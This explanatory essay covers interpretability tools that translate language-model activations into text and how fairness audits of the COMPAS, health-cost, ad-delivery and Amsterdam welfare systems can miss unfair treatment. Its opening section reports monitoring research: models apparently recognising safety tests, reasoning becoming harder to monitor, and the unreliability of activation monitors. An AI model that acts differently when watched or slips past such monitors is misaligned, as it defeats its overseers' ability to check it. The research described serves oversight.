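The newest of these tools writes its findings in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced it at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder uses two adapted copies of the model under study. The first, the translator, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the translator when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The usual measure is

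variance explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activation / error of always guessing the average activation)

so 1 is a perfect copy and 0 is no better than the average. The translators in the study reached 0.6–0.8.

The tool has already helped researchers diagnose real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The tool's translations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue in the message. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, which they confirmed when they found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language.

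But many of the individual statements are false. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four translators that Anthropic released for open-weight models. They compared each statement with the text the model had been processing. Separately, they asked another language model to answer questions about that text using only the translation.

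| Model under study | Questions answered correctly from the translation | Statements that the text contradicted or didn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

A translation tends to get the subject right and the details wrong, so it can be useful even when it is mostly wrong. In one example, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The translation correctly identifies the subject as someone's real name, but gives three invented names. Anthropic's translator for Opus 4.6 did better but had the same weakness. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of its statements about themes were true, compared with 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about finer details.

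Lek and colleagues also tested whether the translations carried more than the general subject. They took pairs of passages such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and measured how much more probable the right answer about who lent the book was with the correct passage's translation than with the other's. Translations that mentioned only the lending of a book would show no difference. After training, the correct translation typically made the right answer about 3 to 11 times as probable, so the translations do carry some specific information.

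A translator can score well on reconstruction even when few of its statements are true. Before the main training, translators learn from summaries in which Claude guesses what the model might be thinking about. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a control in which Claude wrote deliberately false summaries instead. The resulting translator explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one trained normally. Only 0.7% of its statements were true, compared with 7.6% for the normal translator, whose accuracy had fallen from 21% before the main training.

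One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A translator trained only on the paragraph about that last word explained 67% of the variance, so the other paragraphs can contain almost anything. The experiment used one small, dated model and a fifth of Anthropic's training data, and its rates are much worse than those for Opus 4.6. But it undermines the standard used to train the tool. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an accurate reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to recreate the activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does.

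Rewarding true statements directly helps up to a point. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a language model as a judge near the end of training, and the share of accurate statements rose substantially. When they used the judge throughout training, the translations became vague. The judge could check statements only against the text and its likely continuations, and it ignored statements about the model's inner state, which auditors most want to rely on.

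The error rates above have the same gap, because they count only false statements about what the model was reading. Nobody has an independent record of what it was "thinking", so researchers have to test statements about that indirectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined statements saying that Claude suspected it was being tested. These appeared more often in safety tests than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers had rewritten the tests to be more realistic. In another experiment, the model had been told that even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. The researchers edited the translation of the model's activations to describe a penalty instead, converted the original and edited versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random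 change, so the effect didn't come just from disturbing the network.

The lender's question is harder because it is about what the model would have done with a different applicant. Bazzani and Mossing tested something similar with the black-square clue. They collected questions that a small model, Qwen3-8B, got wrong when given the clue. It would have got half of them right without the clue, and they tried to identify that half from the translations. Their improvements to the translator didn't help on this task, and neither did training beyond the first fifth of the run. They also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools that read activations, including these translators, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The activations may hold little information about what the model would have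 done otherwise. If so, a translation that never mentions religion gives the lender little more assurance than a chain of thought that never mentions it.

### Anthropic's position in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break networks into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that it now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

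Translating a network's internals into text has proved easier, and Anthropic already uses it to monitor deployed models. The team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. A monitor that makes many false statements can still be useful if people treat its output as a reason to investigate, as they did with the Russian replies, but it is much less suitable for certifying that nothing is wrong.

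One reason to use such tools now is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. But a lender that rents such a model usually can't inspect its activations, so it would have to rely on the developer to run these checks and report the results.

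## How can a system pass a fairness test and still treat people unfairly?

A lender can count a model's decisions even if it can't inspect the model's activations. Two auditors with the same records and formula will get the same fairness metric, whatever explanation the model generates. But a correctly calculated metric can still hide unfair treatment, most simply when the auditor compares groups that are too broad.

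### Subgroups that cancel out

Suppose 400 people apply for a job, 100 from each of four groups, and hiring software selects these shares of them for interview:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Black | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Both races | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The impact ratio is 40%/40% = 1.0 both by sex and by race. Across the four groups that combine sex and race, it is 20%/60% = 0.33, far below the usual pass mark of 0.8. Black men are a third as likely as white men to get an interview, and white women are a third as likely as Black women.

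In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Their example is a classifier that accepts every Black man, every white woman and nobody else. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race.

A system can pass a fairness test and still treat people unfairly without anyone intending it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes experiments from 2019 in which common methods for making models fairer often equalised results for each single attribute but left substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of attributes. A method that corrects only the totals for each sex and each race does little to constrain the results for each combination of the two.

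Auditors can address this by checking combined groups too, as New York City's hiring rule requires for sex and race or ethnicity, but only for applicants whose sex and race are on record. Checking also gets harder as the number of attributes grows. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations. If each combination had ten applicants and everyone had the same 40% chance of being selected, about six combinations would have nobody selected, just by luck. An auditor also can't require equal treatment for every possible group because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, the people a model got wrong are themselves a group, and the model was wrong about all of them.

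The researchers therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule can define. They proved that even then, finding a group that the model treats unfairly is computationally hard in the worst case. But ordinary learning algorithms can often do it in practice, and they built a system in which one program searches for the worst-treated group while another adjusts the model in response.

One experiment used data about 1,994 American communities to train models to predict which ones had high rates of violent crime. Always predicting low crime would be wrong about 30% of the time. The resulting models ranged from 21% error with no measured unfairness to 12% error with unfairness of 0.025. The unfairness measure multiplies a subgroup's gap in false positive rate by roughly its share of the data, so 0.025 could represent a gap of 5 percentage points for half the communities or 25 points for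 a tenth of them. Weighting by size avoids false alarms about very small groups, but it also means a model can pass despite large gaps for small minorities.

### COMPAS and the choice of metric

An auditor who has the right groups still has to decide what to compare. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Broward County in Florida used it mainly when deciding whether to release people before trial. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of 7,214 defendants there with their arrests over the next two years. It counted any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. The figures come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*:

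| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share flagged among those who didn't reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share missed among those who did | 28% | 48% |
| Precision: share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica correctly reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to have a higher-risk score as white defendants who did not, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Northpointe replied, also correctly, that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both races, as the last row shows.

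The base rates explain most of the conflict. For a group of *N* people, let *p* be the base rate, *v* the tool's precision, and *r* its recall, the share of reoffenders it flags (1 minus the false negative rate).

1. *pN* people reoffend, and the tool flags *rpN* of them.
2. Those correct flags are a share *v* of all flags, so there are *rpN*/*v* flags in total, of which *rpN*(1 − *v*)/*v* are wrong.
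3. (1 − *p*)*N* people don't reoffend. Dividing the wrong flags by this number gives the false positive rate:

false positive rate = *r* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

Now suppose a tool has 60% precision and 60% recall in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
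| Don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

The tool is equally precise in both groups and finds the same share of reoffenders in each, but it is four times as likely to flag someone who won't reoffend in the first group as in the second. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 10% at the same precision would reduce recall there to 15%, so the tool would find only 75 of the 500 reoffenders. By the same formula, a tool's false positive rate can change between testing and use if the base rate changes, even when precision and recall stay the same.

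If Black defendants in the COMPAS data kept their own base rate but had the white defendants' precision and recall, their false positive rate would be 38%. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for about 15 of the 21 percentage points between the two groups' false positive rates. A difference in base rates also explains most of the gap between the 10% and 20% false positive rates of the lender's model at the start. The base rates there were 20% for group A and 30% for group B, and if recall had been 60% in both groups, group B's false positive rate would still have been 17%.

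Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to prove that when base rates differ and a tool is imperfect, equal precision rules out having both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

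- **Calibration:** among people in either group who get a score of 30%, about 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance among reoffenders:** their average score is the same in both groups.
- **Balance among non-reoffenders:** their average score is also the same in both groups.

A scoring system can meet all three conditions only if its predictions are perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. This is true however the scores are assigned, so replacing the software with a judge would not avoid the conflict.

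These theorems do not show that COMPAS was fair, or that a gap as large as the one ProPublica found was unavoidable. They also give no reason to prefer one metric over another, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one. A tool that meets all three conditions can still be a poor one. If two groups have the same base rate, a program that gives everyone that rate as their score meets all three, although it can't tell any two people apart.

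Which metric matters depends partly on what happens to the people a system flags. Chouldechova, who calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", considers a policy under which a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a defendant's penalty. Among people who won't reoffend, the average penalty then differs between two groups by that amount multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. If the label added ten months, the COMPAS gap of 21 points would mean that Black defendants who don't reoffend get penalties about two months longer, on average, than white defendants who don't. But some risk tools are used to direct help to people, and in those cases a false negative may do more harm than a false positive.

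*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the data had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate to 45.1%. The corrected rate is 36.2%, so the base rates and precision figures above are too high, though the false positive and false negative rates hardly change. Northpointe's defence also doesn't extend to comparisons between men and women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women, so a judge who interpreted that rating the same way for both sexes would overestimate the risk from women.

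### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

All these metrics compare a prediction with a recorded outcome, and the record can be biased. In the COMPAS data, "reoffending" means a new arrest. Suppose 40% of each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 90% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The records would show reoffending rates of 36% and 24%. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would have no false positives in either group by those records, but it would still rate the more heavily policed group as more dangerous than the other, even though both reoffend at the same rate.

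In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) measured a problem of this kind in American healthcare. Hospitals use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, such software covers about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained one widely used algorithm's scores, along with medical records and costs, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme.

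The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally well for both races. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor checking whether the same score predicted similar costs for both races would have passed the algorithm.

But the hospital was using predicted cost to find people who needed care, and cost differs from need. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including difficulty reaching a clinic, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because less was spent on their care, the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8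 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

To estimate the effect, the researchers swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was trying to predict, so no real algorithm could have matched it. A more realistic experiment trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each had to predict:

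| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching from predicting cost to predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. But all three models were reasonably good at finding both patients with high costs and patients with many illnesses, so someone comparing only their overall performance could have defended any of them.

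Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but this did little to correct the unfairness. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the simulation had instead picked those with the worst predicted health among patients with similar scores, 26.9% would have been Black.

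The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* identifies the algorithm as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro and reports that New York's financial and health departments called its results unlawful in the state, "whether intentional or not". Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that the departments told Optum, the UnitedHealth company responsible for the software, to stop using it or produce evidence against the study.

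### Equality by making people worse off

A developer can close a gap between two groups by improving results for the worse-off group or by worsening them for the better-off one. Most fairness metrics score both the same. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the second approach *levelling down* when the loss to one group does nothing to help the other. If an employer has a fixed number of jobs, offering more of them to women leaves fewer for men, but this is not levelling down because women gain the jobs that men lose.

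Their main example is a system that predicts who will develop lung cancer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 white and 1,000 Black patients will develop it, and the system flags 800 of the white patients and 600 of the Black patients. The developers lower the risk threshold for Black patients until the system flags 700 of them, then decide that lowering it further would cause too many false alarms. Recall, the share of these future cancer patients that the system flags, is now 80% for white patients and 70% for Black patients. The developers can still make recall equal by relabeling 100 of the flagged white patients as low risk. The system then passes a test for equal recall, but 100 more people miss their follow-up scans and no additional Black patients get one.

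Developers can produce this outcome without intending to. A requirement for equal recall doesn't specify how high recall should be, so 70% in both groups meets it, and so does 0%. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Changing borderline predictions reduces accuracy the least, because those predictions were the least certain. So the most accurate way to close the gap is to change borderline predictions to positive in the worse-off group and to negative in the other. Closing it by raising recall only in the worse-off group would mean changing predictions that are more likely to be right.

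Mittelstadt and colleagues tested two popular fairness toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard datasets about income and credit. Both toolkits brought the groups closer by raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't establish whether the losses were avoidable. They add that fairness reports often give only the gap between groups, so a reader can't tell whether any group ended up worse off. They cite stronger evidence from a 2022 study of image-recognition systems, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in recall but lowered average recall for every group.

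A legal settlement can have the same weakness. In 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department case about discrimination in the delivery of housing ads. Meta agreed to bring the audience that sees each ad closer to the audience eligible to see it, using a measure called variance:

variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the ad's impressions|

An impression is one showing of an ad. Meta weights the eligible audience by how many ads its members normally see. The settlement sets targets for the share of ads whose variance must stay within a limit. For example, among ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% must have a variance by gender of no more than 10%.

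Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, and an ad reaches 6,000 men and 4,000 women once each. Its variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. Meta could reduce this to zero by showing the ad to 2,000 more women. But it could also do so by showing the ad to 2,000 fewer men, or by showing it again to 2,000 women who had already seen it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) identify both loopholes in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They also point out that an ad with a thousand impressions counts as much towards the target as one with a million, so Meta could meet the target by correcting mainly small advertisers' ads.

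They also tested Meta's system by running pairs of campaigns for the same real ads, one with the correction and one without. The correction reduced variance, but it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. An alternative that split an ad's budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost, so the higher cost and smaller reach were avoidable.

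### Choosing which harm to measure

Obermeyer and colleagues used a fairness metric to find the bias in the health algorithm. The algorithm had passed a calibration test that compared the costs of Black and white patients with the same score. The researchers ran much the same test on illness instead of cost, because the programme was meant to help people with complex health needs. The test now measured a harm that mattered, which was sick people missing out on care.

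Mittelstadt and colleagues likewise defend the metrics as warnings that a system may be harming groups in different ways. They object to using equality alone to choose which model to deploy, and suggest treating the choice of metric as a choice of which harm to equalise. In cancer screening, comparing recall means comparing what share of cancers goes undetected in each group. In pretrial decisions, a gap in false positive rates may mean that one group is needlessly detained more often. Stating the harm openly lets others object that it is the wrong one to equalise, a chance they don't get if they are told only that the model passed a fairness test.

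They propose requiring a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. With a minimum recall of 70%, the cancer system would pass at 80% for white patients and 70% for Black patients, and its developers would have no reason to make it miss more cancers in white patients. The ten-point gap may still be unfair, particularly if it comes from poor data on Black patients that the developers could improve. Someone also has to choose the minimum, since a higher one brings more false alarms.

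Other researchers want to compare how decisions affect people instead of comparing the decisions themselves. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that standard metrics define benefit too narrowly. A loan, for example, usually helps a borrower who can repay it and hurts one who can't. Suppose a lender approves 100 people in each of two groups, and 90 repay in the first but only 70 in the second. If repaying leaves a borrower better off by one unit and defaulting leaves them worse off by two, the first group gains 70 units and the second gains 10, despite equal approvals. The work suggests aiming for equal expected benefit, with a baseline for each group based on how it would fare without any fairness requirement, so that equality isn't reached by making a group worse off. This requires putting a value on each consequence, and people may dispute those values more than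 a count of approvals.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions under which a lender can improve on its current algorithm without knowing whether the people it declined would have repaid. When these conditions hold, a different algorithm makes fewer errors in both groups of applicants and doesn't widen the disparity between them, whatever the missing outcomes are within the range the analysis allows. The better algorithm doesn't need an applicant's group as an input.

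## What happened when Amsterdam used a welfare model that had passed its checks?

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. At the time, caseworkers picked out suspicious applications and passed them to investigators, who could request bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced. The city found no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which came from joint reporting by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

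Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and to be right more often about those it did. It also wanted to avoid repeating the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch government used a risk-profiling algorithm to look for fraud and the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### A model whose workings are visible

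The city chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that scores each feature separately and adds up the results:

total = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₅(*x*₁₅)

risk score = σ(total)

Here *b* is a constant, each *x* is one fact about the applicant (a feature), each *f* turns that feature into points, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training starts with every *f* at zero. The program takes one feature, fits a very small decision tree that uses only that feature to correct the model's current errors, and adds a fraction of the correction. It then does the same for the next feature, and cycles through the whole list many times. The corrections for each feature add up to a single curve that anyone can plot. Some versions also include terms for pairs of features.

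Smart Check sent an application for investigation if its score was above 0.56, which corresponds to a total of about 0.24. In an invented example, the constant is −0.30 and an applicant gets +0.40 for having claimed benefits before, −0.10 for her assets, +0.35 for having several addresses on file and nothing for the other twelve features. Her total is 0.35 and her score is 0.59, so the model flags her. If a single address earned no points, her total with one address would be 0 and her score 0.50, so the model would not have flagged her. We can draw this conclusion because the model adds up these points to calculate its score, but SHAP scores don't support such conclusions in general.

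None of the fifteen features was a protected characteristic such as gender or nationality. The city also left out postcodes, a possible proxy for ethnicity, and dropped age after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients.

But the curves can't show whether the model treats groups equally. If migrants tend to have more addresses on file, the model will flag them more often even though it applies the same curve to everyone. The city therefore needed a separate test for bias. The curves also don't show whether having several addresses is a good reason to investigate someone.

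### Equal shares of wrongful investigations

The city decided that the false positive share, the proportion of all people in a group who are wrongly flagged, should be equal across groups. It reasoned that an unjustified investigation harms the person investigated, so no group should bear more of that burden than another. It rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, because it considered that measure too focused on the model's efficiency.

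The choice of metric fits the city's general guidance. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) includes a decision tree for choosing a metric. The tree leads to the false positive share when a system's interventions can hurt people and the developer is concerned about everyone in a group, regardless of what they did. An earlier branch depends on whether the developer trusts the labels, the recorded answers from which the model learns. City staff advise in the handbook that the labels in most datasets can be trusted. The city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that its labelling for Smart Check was open to subjective interpretation.

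The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

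| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but against Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag was more likely to be wrong when the applicant was Dutch. If the city had chosen the last measure, it might have corrected the model in the opposite direction.

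The table also implies that the labels marked about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones as deserving investigation. As with COMPAS, this difference in base rates could produce most of the gap in false positive rates. Even if the model had had the same precision and recall for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones, its false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would have been 43%. But this explanation depends on the labels being right. If staff were too ready to judge a foreign applicant's file suspicious, some of the 60% had done nothing wrong, and the model's true error rate for non-Dutch applicants was higher than the table shows.

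The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting the training data

As a remedy, the team used *reweighting*, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Among applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, the city gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among applicants whose cases had not deserved investigation.

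A standard formula for the weights is

weight = (group's share of all cases × label's share of all cases) / share of cases with both

Suppose the data contain 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom did. Each of the 60 non-Western applicants who deserved investigation gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.5)/0.3 = 0.83, and each of the other 40 gets 1.25. Each of the 40 Western applicants who deserved investigation gets 1.25, and each of the other 60 gets 0.83. With these weights, each group counts as 50 cases that deserved investigation and 50 that didn't. Nationality no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so the model gains less from using other features as proxies for nationality.

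This worked on the test data. Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the team could continue "because it was fair".

The city corrected only for nationality, however. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap, which the city hadn't checked for. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially.

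By this point the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved Smart Check. But in March 2022 the Participation Council called for an end to the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that profiling every applicant to find them was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results by nationality could hide unfair treatment of narrower groups, such as women with a migration background.

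### The 2023 pilot

In the pilot, which ended in August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Both biases had reversed since the first test. The model was supposed to reduce investigations, but it mostly increased them, and its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been.

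The city's own account is more favourable. A project page on Openresearch.amsterdam, a site for the city's research, describes a final evaluation in which the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with the journalists' findings, because a system that flags more people and is right equally often must also wrongly flag more people. The accounts may conflict because there was no clean comparison. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. According to the Pulitzer Center article, however, a human reviewed each application alongside the model.

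In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The team had wanted about another year to refine the model, but de Koning accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. The city council backed the decision the following April. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

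The Dutch government's public Algorithm Register still lists Smart Check, under the title *Researchworthiness*, with the status "Out of use". The entry was last changed in September 2025. Under the heading of equal treatment, it still includes the claim, in machine-translated English, that "the developed model treats different groups more equally than it does now", where "now" refers to the caseworkers' process. The test data supported this claim, but the entry contains nothing about the pilot's results, so a resident who read it would come away with more confidence in the model than the city had.

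### Why the results changed

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which reflect caseworkers' decisions about whom to investigate and investigators' opinions of what they found. These cases were also a poor sample of the people the model would later assess, because caseworkers had already picked them out as suspicious. The model therefore mostly learned to distinguish between suspicious applications, and its training data included few ordinary ones.

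More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population. A model trained on such data will overestimate the risk of a typical applicant. If exactly half of the training cases and 7% of real applications deserve investigation, and nothing else differs, the model's odds must be multiplied by 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075, to correct them. The city would have investigated applicants with a score of 0.56, which is equivalent to odds of 1.27. The correction reduces those odds to 0.096, a probability of about 9%.

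Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low, which it considers easy to fix. The reversed biases are harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected if the difference between nationalities was larger in the old investigations than among new applicants. That would explain the result for Dutch applicants, but it could explain the result for women only indirectly, because the city hadn't reweighted by gender. The staff who reviewed the flags may also have affected the figures. If they cleared women more readily than men, women would have more recorded false positives even if the model's flags were equally accurate for both.

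Chance is another possible explanation, because 1,600 applications is a small sample. If the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the women's rate would be about 22% higher, but a gap at least that large in either direction would arise about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. With 160 men and 195 women wrongly flagged, it would arise only about 4% of the time. The city was therefore not necessarily being evasive when it called its bias analysis inconclusive. The same caution applies to the near-equality that reweighting produced on the test data, which the city took as grounds to go ahead.

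The investigators' evidence also has limits. European data protection law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests and the city ran them, returning totals for eight groups, such as women, people under 30 and full-time parents. The journalists had to trust these totals, though they saw no sign of manipulation and the results largely agreed with the city's internal reports. But when the city reran its analysis, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data. Some results for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall picture was the same. Because the totals covered only one characteristic at a time, they also can't settle de Zwart's concern about migrant women.

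### Safeguard or bad idea?

The Pulitzer Center article acknowledges that the pilot can be seen as a success, because the city tried the model on a limited number of people, measured the results, and scrapped it before it could affect many more. This counts in the city's favour, since Lighthouse Reports had previously found that Rotterdam never tested whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Still, Amsterdam found the problems by measuring live results, after the legal reviews, the readable model and the successful bias test had all supported going ahead. By then, the model's failures had already affected real applicants.

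De Zwart doesn't think a better test would have saved the project. He told the journalists that the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and had still pursued "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". In his view, past data can't justify judgements about what a particular citizen will do, and the city would do better to build an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Amnesty International similarly wants governments banned from using risk-profiling algorithms, and wants public bodies to stop using them without waiting for a ban (van Trigt, 2026). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that audits such systems for government ministries, would allow them for welfare under strict conditions.

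Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that cancelling it was also a choice, because it returned applicants to a process that the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminates. She says the council had always maintained this, but she never saw it as a reason to add an algorithm. The city set out to correct the model's bias but made no comparable effort with its caseworkers. It has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times.

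## Why do language models that pass bias tests discriminate in realistic use?

Amsterdam's welfare model treated Western and non-Western applicants almost equally on test data, but new biases appeared in the pilot. Bias tests of language models can mislead in a similar way. An applicant's race may have no effect on a model's output when the prompt is short and generic, but may change the output when the prompt is more like one an employer or lender would write.

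### A company name and a hiring target

Bias tests for language models usually copy an experiment that economists run on employers. Researchers put the same résumé under names that suggest different races or genders and compare how often each version gets an interview. Earlier studies found that language models passed if the prompt told them not to discriminate.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) began by confirming this result in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They used résumés from IT workers and four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In this simple setting, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by about 2 percentage points at most.

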